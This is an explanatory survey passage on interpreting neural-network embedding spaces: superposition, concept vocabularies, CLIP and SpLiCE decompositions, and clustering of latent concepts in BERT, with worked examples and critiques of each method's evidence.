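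The regions are somewhat coherent regardless of how people describe them. In networks trained only to tell cats from dogs, 35% to 41% of the images in a region were of the same breed as the original, compared with 23% to 28% of the nearest neighbours by cosine. But the explanations of errors rely mostly on example pictures. Highlighted legs suggest why a network predicted "Saluki", and shortening the legs in the picture to see whether the prediction changes would be a stronger test.

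Ordinary photographs make it difficult to separate a shared background from a learned association between objects. Aminoff, Baror and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior*, got around this by using objects on white backgrounds. They chose 73 pairs that belong to the same context, such as a bicycle and a helmet, with five photographs of each object. They then showed the photographs to VGG16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, and correlated the internal vectors. (This correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's own average from its entries.)

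Objects from the same context were on average 2.01 times as similar as unrelated objects in the last hidden layer, excluding two extreme pairs. For photographs of the same kind of object, the ratio was 3.05. Ten other network designs also represented objects from the same context as more similar than unrelated ones. But objects from the same context were no more alike than unrelated ones in their pixels or in a standard measure of image edges.

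Backgrounds in the test photographs can't explain this result. Aminoff and colleagues attribute it to co-occurrence in the training data, which seems the most likely explanation. But they didn't retrain the network without the photographs that show both objects together, and their measures of visual similarity are crude enough to miss a shared material or a similar part. Among the related pairs, the network's similarities also correlated only weakly with people's ratings of relatedness (between 0.20 and 0.23).

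### Too few dimensions

Superposition could make two classes overlap even if they have no connection in the data. A network may need to store more features than its embedding space has dimensions, in which case their directions can't all be at right angles. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, say that features are in superposition if each one's direction has a non-zero dot product with at least one other's and a decoder can still recover their values accurately.

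They study this with autoencoders, networks that compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then try to reconstruct the list. The reconstructed value of feature i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is the feature's true value, wᵢ is its direction and bᵢ is a constant. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum over the other features is called interference.

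Suppose "sombrero" and "fire engine" have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.3, and the constant is −0.3. If only a fire engine is present, the value for "sombrero" is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which is correct. If only a sombrero is present, the value is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which clearly indicates a sombrero. The overlap therefore does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

Nothing in the data determines which unrelated features overlap, so the overlapping pairs should vary between networks that start from different random weights. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this by training ten small classifiers for each setting and checking whether the same classes were close in different models. With six classes in two dimensions and uncorrelated inputs, the cosines between class vectors had an average correlation of only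 0.18 between models. When all the inputs were correlated, this rose to 0.92. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17 and 0.80.

Retraining the network several times is a good way to check whether two classes are close by chance. If "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" are close in one network but far apart in nine others, we don't need a shared concept like Mexico to explain it. If they are close in all ten, the cause is probably something in the data or the training targets, but it could be photographs that contain both, or similar backgrounds such as yellow walls, as easily as a shared concept.

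Superposition doesn't always produce arbitrary neighbours. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to encode which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. When the encoded vector had only 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights.

Interference can help when features are correlated. "December" often appears with "Christmas", so an overlap between their directions helps to reconstruct one from the other. Allowing this overlap also requires smaller weights. In the idealised case, the sum of the squared weights is about equal to the number of dimensions (200), whereas keeping all the words distinct and filtering out the interference would take a sum close to the number of words (10,000). Having fewer dimensions than words can therefore strengthen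 the effect of co-occurrence, and the resulting neighbours should reappear after retraining.

The usual account predicts that uncorrelated features will have small overlaps or point in opposite directions, since ReLU removes negative interference. A cosine of 0.8 between two independent classes would therefore be surprising, but it can't be ruled out, because a network may store two features along the same line in different ways.

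A small text classifier from 2026 does this. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, set it as a puzzle, and one solver described the analysis in a forum post. The classifier detects eight properties of a short text, including whether it mentions food and whether it mentions a country, each with over 95% accuracy. The solver trained probes on a 64-dimensional hidden layer and scored them by AUC, the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

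Linear probes scored above 0.99 for the other seven properties but 0.487 for "country". A small non-linear probe reached 0.987, so the information was present but not linearly decodable. The solver then fitted a curved boundary that depended mostly on one axis. That axis had a cosine of 0.87 with the direction for "food".

A text's position on this axis is the projection of its vector onto the "food" direction. The projection is positive for texts that mention food and negative for texts that don't. It is near zero for texts that mention a country and large in either direction for texts that don't. The squared projection, which ignores the sign, predicted "country" on its own with an AUC of 0.976.

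The country and food labels were independent in the solver's data, so national cuisines don't explain why the two share an axis. Of 1,500 texts, 746 mentioned a country and 751 mentioned food, so we would expect about 373 to mention both by chance. In fact 365 did, a PMI of about −0.02. Since the classifier was built as a puzzle, its makers may have put the two features on the same axis on purpose, so it is not evidence of how often ordinary networks store features this way.

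## How is a vector described by concepts chosen in advance?

The solver of the food-and-country puzzle had labels for eight properties and tested them one at a time. Finding what "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" share this way would require guessing the right property first. Several methods avoid this by comparing a vector with a whole concept vocabulary, a fixed list of named concepts that can have thousands of entries, and reporting the concepts that fit best. If "Mexico" ranks near the top for both classes, it is a candidate explanation for their closeness.

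### A list of similarities

If a network accepts text, the simplest way to get a vector for a concept is to feed the network the concept's name. Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, do this for models that turn sentences into embeddings. Their method, which they presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2023, has three steps:

1. Embed the name of each concept in the vocabulary, such as the Wikipedia category "Public health", with the model under study.
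2. Embed the text of interest with the same model.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the text's vector and each concept's vector.

If l is the text's vector and ĉ₁ to ĉₙ are the concept vectors, the description is the list

(cos(l, ĉ₁), cos(l, ĉ₂), …, cos(l, ĉₙ))

and people usually read only its highest entries. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the top three categories were "Viruses", "Disease outbreaks" and "Virus taxonomy". The method needs no training and no access to the inside of the model.

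Two close vectors will have similar lists of concepts, whatever the vocabulary. Suppose "sombrero" has a cosine of 0.8 with "Chihuahua" and 0.9 with "Mexican culture". These are angles of about 37 and 26 degrees, so "Chihuahua" can be at most 63 degrees from "Mexican culture", and their cosine is at least 0.46. A concept that fits one of the classes very well must therefore fit the other to some extent, even if the two are close for another reason, such as yellow walls. Finding "Mexican culture" high on both lists partly restates the closeness we wanted to explain. Finding that it fits these two classes better than it fits other hats and dogs would be more informative.

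A concept's vector also depends on how the model represents its name. With a larger vocabulary, the fifth-best category for the sentence about the virus was "Viral marketing", which has little to do with viruses beyond the word "viral". For a sentence about the search for life on Mars, "Mesozoic life" and "Paleozoic life" ranked second and third.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Wikipedia's categories form a network in which broad categories lead to narrower ones. Simhi and Markovitch define a category's depth as the smallest number of steps from the root. There are 37 categories at depth 1, 706 at depth 2 and 3,467 at depth 3. At depth 1, the best matches for the virus sentence were "Mass media", "People" and "Health", which are too general to be useful. At depth 3, they were "Viruses", "Infectious diseases" and "Disease outbreaks". However, most of the 3,467 categories at that depth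 are unrelated to any given text.

Simhi and Markovitch therefore add subcategories only for the categories most similar to the texts. Their algorithm starts with the 37 broad categories and computes each one's average similarity to a sample of texts. It then takes the category with the highest average, adds the best of its subcategories, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. In most of their experiments this size was 768, the number of dimensions in their main model's embeddings.

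Links between Wikipedia categories can be loose, so the algorithm scores each link to decide which subcategories are best. The score depends on how many parent categories the subcategory shares with the parent's other subcategories, on the assumption that things of the same kind tend to be filed under the same categories. Simhi and Markovitch also delete the lowest-scoring 35% of each category's parent links.

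This makes the vocabulary more relevant, but the choice of sample texts then influences the explanation. If we refined the vocabulary with articles about Mexico, it would fill up with Mexican categories, and some of them would probably rank high for both "sombrero" and "Chihuahua". A fair vocabulary would cover other countries in as much detail as Mexico and include rival explanations such as festivals, costumes and pets.

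### Does the list preserve what the embedding contains?

Simhi and Markovitch first checked whether classifiers make the same decisions from the lists as from the original embeddings. Comparing accuracy isn't enough for this, because two classifiers can each be right 80% of the time and agree on only 60% of cases. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

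If two classifiers agree on 60% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance level gives 0.

Simhi and Markovitch used seven collections of texts sorted by topic. Kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.95 with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and from 0.73 to 0.97 with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each text the label of the texts closest to it. The largest loss of accuracy was on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, where random forests fell from 68.0% on the original embeddings to 56.4% on the lists. They left out tasks such as detecting whether a review is positive, because their Wikipedia vocabulary lacks the necessary concepts.

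Another of their tests is closer to explaining why things are neighbours. They took 1,000 sets of three sentences from Wikipedia articles and tested which of two sentences was closer to the third. The original embeddings and the lists of 3,467 similarities agreed in 82% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. So the lists preserve much, but not all, of the arrangement of the space.

Simhi and Markovitch point out that this kind of agreement can't show that the concepts are the right ones. If a method named each dimension of the embedding with a random English word, a classifier trained on the renamed dimensions would agree with the original in 100% of cases, because the numbers are the same. The description would consist of ordinary words, but people would learn nothing about the model from it.

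To rule this out, they tested whether the concept names convey what the embedding contains. They reduced four of the collections to two classes each and trained classifiers on the original embeddings. Three graduate students then saw only the top three concepts for each text and chose between the two classes by majority vote. The students had no training examples, so they could rely only on what the concept names mean.

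| Collection | Kappa, random forest | Kappa, nearest neighbours | Students' agreement with random forest | Students' agreement with nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BBC News | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Ohsumed | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Yahoo | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The first two columns of numbers come from the earlier test with all the classes. The last two show the share of texts on which the students chose the same class as the classifier. A nearest-centroid classifier picks the class whose average embedding is closest.

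The choice of texts makes this test stricter than it looks. For each collection, Simhi and Markovitch picked ten texts that the random forest had classified correctly and ten that it had misclassified (only seven for Ohsumed, a medical collection). On AG News, students who always named the true class would have agreed with the random forest on half of the texts, so the 85% agreement means that the concepts often led students to the classifier's mistakes as well as to its correct answers. Random names could not have done this.

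The samples are very small, though. The 65% agreement on Yahoo is 13 texts out of 20, and coin flips would do at least that well about 13% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 17 out of 20 on AG News. I take the results as good evidence that the names carry information about the embedding in some collections, but weak evidence of how much.

Simhi and Markovitch also replaced the students with three language models, which compared the top three concepts with the class names. They ran the same test on methods that attach a fixed word or category to each dimension, a more sensible version of the random-word idea. Their own method did better in 22 of 24 comparisons.

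All of these tests concern topics of whole texts, and most of them use one model. An example with a single word is harder to interpret. When Simhi and Markovitch followed the word "Government" through the layers of BERT, "Transport", "Medicine" and "Corruption" rose from low ranks to the top in the last layer. BERT's last layer may associate government with transport, or some concept vectors may be hubs, which rank high for many unrelated words. To tell which, we would need to see the top concepts for words unrelated to government, such as "teapot".

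### Learning concept vectors from examples

An ordinary image classifier has no text input, so we can't feed it the name "Mexico". Instead, we can train probes for a vocabulary of concepts.

Researchers tried this with words when BERT was still new. Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke, in *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation*, trained a small network that takes a word's vector and gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of 637 concepts. The training examples came from the Microsoft Concept Graph, a large database of facts such as "a chair is furniture". To choose good examples, they scored each pair of an instance i and a concept c by

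rep(i, c) = P(c | i) × P(i | c)

which is high only if the instance suggests the concept and the concept also suggests the instance. "Chair" is a few thousand times more representative of "furniture" than "car" is.

The trained network was more selective than cosine similarity. For "listening", the 25 concepts with the highest cosines included "personality" and "filling", but the network gave both low scores. However, it often predicted wrong concepts or missed correct ones. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.22. The score was 0.81 for "province" and 0 for "location", "dish", "meal" and "salad". Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that concepts with sharp boundaries are easier to predict, but have no explanation for the failure on food concepts.

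This failure matters if we want to know whether a dish and a garment are close because they come from the same country. A more basic obstacle is that the training data consist of "is a" facts, which express taxonomic relations. Such a network could learn that Laos and Peru are both countries, but none of its 637 outputs would mean "belongs with Mexico" unless someone added examples of that relation.

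A trained network can also detect concepts that have no single direction, such as "country" in the puzzle classifier. This helps show what a vector contains, but it is less useful for explaining cosines, because texts that match on such a concept can still lie far apart.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned concept vectors for image classifiers, mainly AlexNet, an early deep network. Its layers consist of filters, units that scan the picture and respond wherever they find a certain pattern. Earlier work had looked for the one filter that best matches each concept. Fong and Vedaldi instead learned a weight for every filter in a layer, using more than 60,000 pictures with labels for 1,197 objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts. To predict whether a picture contains a concept, they compute

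p = σ(b + Σₖ wₖ Āₖ)

where Āₖ is filter k's average response over the picture, wₖ is its weight, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. The list of weights is the concept's vector. In a second version, they learned weights that mark which pixels belong to the concept.

In AlexNet's last layer of filters, the weighted combination predicted whether a concept was present at least as well as the best single filter for 88% of concepts, and marked the concept's pixels at least as well for 76%. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training pictures or very small objects. Many filters also helped represent several concepts, and one responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Naming each filter after one concept would miss most of these relationships between filters and concepts.

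Fong and Vedaldi then compared the concept vectors with each other, and the neighbours depended on how they had learned the vectors:

| Concept | Nearest when marking pixels | Nearest when predicting presence |
|---|---|---|
| dog | cat (0.81), horse (0.73) | muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65) |
| house | building (0.77), henhouse (0.62) | path (0.56), dacha (0.54) |
| wheel | bicycle (0.86), motorbike (0.66) | headlight (0.66), car (0.53) |

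A vector that marks a dog's pixels has to separate the dog from its background, and mostly the same filters will do this for a cat. A vector that predicts whether a dog is somewhere in the picture can use anything that tends to appear with dogs. Among these presence vectors, "bedroom" was closest to "headboard" (cosine 0.90) and "bed" (0.85), and "street" was closest to "sidewalk" and "streetlight". The contrast between pixel and presence vectors isn't perfect, since "muzzle" also had a cosine of 0.73 with "dog" among the pixel vectors.

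The two columns use the same network and differ only in the task for which Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights. So if someone reports that the concept vectors for "sombrero" and "Mexico" are close, we need to know how they learned the vectors. If they used presence labels, the vectors may be close because sombreros and Mexican scenes occur together in the training photographs.

### One vector or many?

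Net2Vec gives each concept a single vector. This works well for a concept whose examples the network represents similarly, but "Mexico" might cover dishes, street scenes and wrestling masks. Suppose the network represents these three by the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average points along (1, 1, 1) and has a cosine of only 0.58 with each. An image unrelated to Mexico that has a little of all three properties could match the average better than any dish or mask does.

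*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) learns a separate vector for a concept in each picture. Each vector separates the concept's pixels from the background in that picture only, and the collection of vectors shows how the concept is spread through the embedding space. A cluster of vectors suggests a sub-concept, and an area where vectors for two concepts mix suggests that the network confuses them.

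Mikriukov and colleagues found that concepts often split or overlapped in the six networks and three datasets they studied. A network may represent nearby and distant cars differently, and in an early layer of an object detector called DETR, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. A single vector trained on as few as 50 to 100 pictures can average out the smaller sub-concepts. A weakness of vectors for individual pictures is that they also depend on the background behind the object, though Mikriukov and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets researchers study the influence of backgrounds.

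Separate vectors for parts of "Mexico", such as festivals and desert landscapes, could help test a claim that Mexico is what sombreros and Chihuahuas have in common. If sombreros are close to the festivals vector and Chihuahuas to the desert landscapes vector, both are close to something Mexican, but not to the same thing.

### Adding up words

CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Its training moves the embedding of an image towards that of its caption, so we can describe an image embedding with the embeddings of words. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) does this by writing each image embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings.

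Bhalla and colleagues built their vocabulary from the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of images from the web. They removed pornographic and similar content, and pruned the list so that no two concepts have a cosine similarity above 0.9. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate cones, so the researchers subtracted the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept embedding, then scaled all vectors to length 1.

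If z is the resulting image vector, C contains the concept vectors as columns and w is the list of their weights, the ideal problem is

minimise ‖w‖₀ over w ≥ 0, subject to cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε

The term ‖w‖₀ counts the weights that aren't zero, so this asks for the smallest set of words whose weighted sum points almost exactly where the image does. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier version:

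minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁ over w ≥ 0

The first term is the squared distance between the weighted sum of word vectors and the image vector. The second is λ times the sum of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. With λ around 0.2 to 0.3, each image gets about 5 to 20 concepts. The method excludes negative weights because it is hard to say what "minus tiger" would mean.

If all concept vectors are at right angles to each other, each weight is the concept's similarity to the image minus λ, or zero if that is negative. Suppose a photograph of a sombrero has a similarity of 0.7 with both "hat" and "Mexico", and 0.1 with both "dog" and "snow". With λ = 0.25, "hat" and "Mexico" each get a weight of 0.45, and the other two get zero.

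If we add the word "fiesta" to the vocabulary, with a vector exactly halfway between "hat" and "Mexico", the best solution gives "fiesta" a weight of 0.74 and every other word zero. This is because using one word that covers both directions incurs a smaller penalty than using two. "Mexico" drops out of the explanation although neither the network nor the photograph has changed. A list of similarities would put "fiesta" first and keep "Mexico" at 0.7. So a word's absence from a SpLiCE explanation doesn't show that the vector lacks the concept, and its presence depends on which other words are in the vocabulary.

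The method assumes that CLIP combines concepts roughly by adding them. Bhalla and colleagues checked this by placing two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. The embedding of the combined image was close to an average of the two separate embeddings, with weights of 0.48 and 0.45. This weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the combined image's embedding, so addition is only a fair approximation.

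The evidence on whether the words reproduce the embedding is mixed. They preserve much of CLIP's accuracy at classifying images, far more than a vocabulary of 15,000 random directions does. But the cosine between their sum and the original vector is often no higher than with the random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because CLIP also encodes things with no meaning that words could capture.

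That may well be right, but it makes closeness harder to explain. Suppose each of two embeddings consists of a part that the words reproduce, of length 0.6, and a remainder at right angles to it, of length 0.8. Even if the word parts are identical, they contribute only 0.6² = 0.36 to the cosine. The remainders can contribute up to 0.8² = 0.64, so most of a cosine of 0.8 might come from the parts that the words don't reproduce.

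SpLiCE seems more useful for suggesting what to look for in the pictures. Bhalla and colleagues added up the concepts for all images in a class. They found that "lilac flowers" was prominent for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and purple flowers appear in nearly half of that class's validation pictures. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the top ten concepts for "woman", and at least 70 of the 600 pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. If the lists for sombreros and Chihuahuas both contained "yellow wall", we could check the photographs for yellow walls.

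*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies SpLiCE to embeddings of geographic locations, and *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) adapts it to video for comparison with other methods. In the video experiments, a penalty of 0.1 left about 38 to 42 concepts per clip on two of the datasets, several times as many as in the original work, so the researcher partly chooses how long an explanation is. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses SpLiCE to compare CLIP's text embeddings before and after training on a task, and acknowledges that it includes no intervention test.

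Other work has moved away from single words. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) describes images with longer phrases, such as one about a butterfly feeding on a flower, and finds that the reconstruction gets closer to the original as the number of concepts grows. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) decomposes image embeddings without building them from word vectors, and needs text only to produce provisional labels or interpret the result.

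### From describing an image to explaining a prediction

CLIP can classify images without extra training by comparing an image's embedding with the text embedding of each class name and picking the closest. In March 2026, a team that includes Ozdemir and Christensen published a method that splits this comparison into concepts. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, give each concept j a direction aⱼ and compute the score of class k for image x as

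score(x, k) = Σⱼ (vₓ · aⱼ)(tₖ · aⱼ)

where vₓ is the image's embedding and tₖ is the embedding of the class name. A concept contributes a lot if both the image and the class name reach far along its direction. The explanation lists the concepts with the largest products. For ImageNet, the vocabulary has 4,751 short phrases that the language model GPT-3 generated from the class names, such as "a red head" or "large wings".

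Using the text embedding of the phrase as aⱼ, as in Simhi and Markovitch's method, failed completely in a test on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes. Ozdemir and colleagues divided the classes into 80 for training and 20 for testing. With the untrained text embeddings, accuracy was 1.3% on the training classes and zero on the test classes. Giving every image the same training label would produce about the same result, since that label would be right for one training class in 80, or 1.25%, and for none of the test classes.

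The cone of text embeddings is a likely reason. The phrases' vectors have an average cosine of 0.69 with each other, and the component they share contributes to all 4,751 products. The class name with the largest component in that shared direction can then score highest for every image. So a list of similarities to concept names can lose the information needed to tell classes apart with CLIP, even if such lists preserve a sentence model's neighbours fairly well, as in Simhi and Markovitch's test with three sentences.

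Ozdemir and colleagues therefore train the directions to stay near the text embeddings of their phrases and to make the new scores reproduce CLIP's probabilities. After training, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 67.5% for the 80 classes and 69.0% for the other 20, compared with 68.0% and 70.7% for CLIP. SpLiCE, which they ran with its default settings on the same version of CLIP, reached 37.1% and 40.9%. Their method chose the same class as CLIP for 93% of images on ImageNet-100 and 72% on the full ImageNet.

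The trained directions may no longer represent the concepts they are named after. Their average cosine with the original text embeddings is 0.65, which Ozdemir and colleagues take as a sign that they have kept their meaning. But before training, the embeddings of two different phrases already have an average cosine of 0.69. The trained direction labelled "feathers" may therefore be no closer to the original embedding of "feathers" than the embedding of some other phrase is. A better test would check whether each direction is closer to its own phrase than to any other.

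The example explanations fit this doubt. Many are sensible, such as "a red crest on the head" for the bird called a cardinal, but the cardinal's list also included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. For a picture of the sea, the list included a hammock and a paddleboard that weren't in the picture. Hammocks are associated with the seaside, and the class name is part of the calculation, so the word "sea" can put them on the list even if the image contributes little. Similarly, "Mexico" might appear in the explanation for a sombrero because CLIP has learned from captions what the word "sombrero" goes with. We could separate the two sources by comparing the image's factor with the class name's factor instead of looking only at their product.

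Ozdemir and colleagues also removed the ten most important concepts from the score, which changed the predicted class for 16.9% of 5,000 images, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten random concepts. They conclude that CLIP uses these concepts causally, but they changed only their own formula, not CLIP's computation. Because the score is a sum, removing its largest terms must lower it more than removing random ones, however the terms are labeled.

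The two training goals also conflict. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave much more weight to reproducing CLIP's probabilities, accuracy rose slightly, but unrelated concepts appeared among the top ones. With that goal alone, the method matched CLIP almost exactly, at 68.0% and 70.8%, but training no longer linked the directions to their names.

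## How are concepts found in the space and then named?

A fixed vocabulary, like a probe, can reveal only the concepts that someone thought to include. Other methods search the embedding space for groups or directions, called latent concepts, without using labels. People or language models then name them.

### Clustering words in context

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, searched for groups of words. In BERT, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, so the same word can belong to different groups in different sentences. Their method has four steps:

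1. Take 250,000 sentences from news articles and keep about 210,000 word occurrences, leaving out function words such as "the", words that occur only once and very frequent words.
2. Run the sentences through BERT and record the vector of each occurrence at every layer. If BERT splits a word into pieces, average the vectors of the pieces.
3. Sort each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters.
4. Show annotators the words of a cluster in their sentences, and ask whether the cluster is meaningful and what to call it.

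The clustering works from the bottom up. Each vector starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and their clusters' averages. For clusters with n₁ and n₂ vectors and averages μ₁ and μ₂, the addition is

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

Merging two single vectors that are a distance of 1 apart adds 0.5, while merging two clusters of ten vectors each, whose averages are the same distance apart, adds 5. Whether "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" end up together therefore depends on how close they are to each other and how many other vectors surround them. The vectors' lengths also matter, unlike with cosine similarity.

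Three annotators examined 279 of the 1,000 clusters from BERT's last layer and found 243 of them (87%) meaningful. They used 174 different labels, of which 152 described meanings and the rest described spelling, word forms or position in the sentence. A cluster could have several labels. For example, a cluster of German footballers' first names at the start of sentences would get labels for the country, the sport, the type of name and the position in the sentence.

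Some clusters grouped words by country or region. One contained places in Germany, and others each contained personal names from one part of the world. The name "Musa", which appeared in a list of footballers who had received bookings, was in a cluster of names that Dalvi and colleagues associate with the Arab region. Nothing in the sentence indicates where Musa comes from, so BERT must have learned the association from other texts. But the members of such a cluster are all names or all places, so they share a kind as well as a region, unlike a hat and a dog.

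The number of clusters also affects which concepts appear. Percentages such as "9.6%" and amounts of money such as "9.6 billion" formed two neighbouring clusters, which would merge into "decimal numbers" with fewer clusters. Annotators judged that 142 of 187 clusters could be combined with their neighbour into a meaningful larger group. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters by trial because two standard methods for choosing the number gave unreliable results.

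### Matching clusters to known categories

Annotation by hand is slow, so Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, replaced the annotators with lists of categories. Their framework, ConceptX, clusters the vectors of seven language models in the same way and compares each cluster with parts of speech, WordNet categories, psychological word lists, word endings, capitalisation and so on. If C is the set of words in a cluster and H is the set of words in a human-defined category, the two are aligned when

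|C ∩ H| / |C| ≥ 0.9

so at least 90% of the cluster must belong to the category. This is the rule in the earlier BERT study. The formula printed for ConceptX divides by the size of H instead, which would require a single cluster to contain 90% of all nouns before it could count as a noun cluster. That is probably a slip in the notation.

Averaged over layers, the share of clusters that matched some category ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R, a multilingual model. BERT reached 47.2%. The figures for multilingual models are high in large part because many of their clusters group words by spelling. These models split words into smaller pieces, and up to 48% of a model's clusters consisted of words that share a letter sequence. This happens mostly in the lower layers, where two unrelated words can be close because they contain the same piece.

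A cluster can match a category that doesn't explain why its words are together. Suppose a cluster contains "sombrero", "Chihuahua", "taco" and "mariachi". ConceptX would count it as aligned because all four words are nouns, but "teapot" is also a noun and isn't in the cluster. The four words are all associated with Mexico, but none of the categories captures that.

Conversely, many unmatched clusters have an obvious meaning. One mixed the names of countries and other political entities with the related adjectives, a pairing like "France" and "French". Sajjad and colleagues could account for most unmatched clusters by combining three categories. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any group of words is easier to cover when we can choose three categories instead of one.

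Bottom-up clustering also needs the distances between all pairs of vectors, which take about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) therefore tried k-means in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of vectors rather than the square of that number, so it can handle much more text, larger models such as Llama 2, and phrases as well as single words.

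Hawasly and colleagues trained BERT further to recognise parts of speech, then clustered the same 245,000 vectors with each algorithm. They raised the threshold for a match to 95%. At that threshold, 60.2% of the K-means clusters matched a part of speech, compared with 47.8% of the bottom-up clusters. Both algorithms recovered 60% of the parts of speech in at least one cluster.

The vectors were identical, so this difference of 12 percentage points comes entirely from the algorithm. Two words may share a cluster under one algorithm but not another, so a claim that they belong to the same latent concept should hold under both. The score also measures agreement with categories people already have, so it can't be used to tell which algorithm is better at finding concepts nobody has listed.

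### Having a language model write the names

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, gave ChatGPT the words in each cluster and asked for a short label. They labeled about 39,000 clusters from several models this way. Three people judged the quality of ChatGPT's labels for BERT clusters that already had labels from the earlier human annotation.

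The majority found 244 of 269 labels acceptable. Of these, they judged 181 accurate (about two thirds of all the labels) and 60 imprecise. They preferred ChatGPT's label in 82 cases and the human one in 58, and considered the two equally good in 121.

Many of ChatGPT's errors came from assigning a shared meaning to words that had something else in common. It labelled a cluster of verbs in the third person singular as actions and events in news articles. It labelled a cluster of cricket scores "Numerical Data", and corrected the label only after Mousi and colleagues added the sentences containing the scores. A list of class names from an image classifier has the same weakness. Given only "sombrero" and "Chihuahua", a language model will very likely produce the label "Mexico", whatever the photographs look like.

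ChatGPT also labelled 21 of 26 clusters that human annotators had found uninterpretable. Mousi and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to process large amounts of text. I find that hard to accept without a control, since a language model asked for a label will usually produce one. We could give it random lists of words and count how many it labels, or give people a cluster's label and see whether they can pick out its members from among other words.

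Some labels link different kinds of things, such as "Scandinavian/Nordic names and places" and "Names of people and places in the Middle East". Probes trained to recognise members of these two clusters were both 97% accurate, with selectivity of 0.22 and 0.06 respectively. Selectivity is usually a probe's accuracy minus that of a similar probe trained on arbitrary labels. At 0.06, a probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well, so the 97% is weak evidence that BERT represents the Middle Eastern group in any special way.

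### Regions in the input embeddings

The association between names and places also appears before a model has processed any context. Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, studied the input vectors of ALBERT, T5 and Llama 3, three language models with different designs. They connected each token to its k nearest neighbours by cosine distance and gave the connection between tokens i and j the weight

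w(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d(i, j) is the distance between them and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The value σᵢ adjusts how quickly the weights fall, so that they add up to log₂ k for each token. Because connections have degrees of strength, the result is called a fuzzy graph.

Suppose a token has four neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The weights must add up to log₂ 4 = 2, which gives 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Another token, with neighbours at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, gets the same weights. If the distance is 1 minus the cosine, the first token's nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.9 and the second's has a cosine of 0.4, but both connections have a weight of 1. The graph therefore shows which tokens are closest to each other in their part of the space, but not how close they are.

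The next step divides the graph into communities, groups of tokens with stronger connections to each other than we would expect by chance. The Louvain algorithm does this by moving tokens between groups to increase a quantity called modularity:

Q = (1 / 2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ / 2m] δ(i, j)

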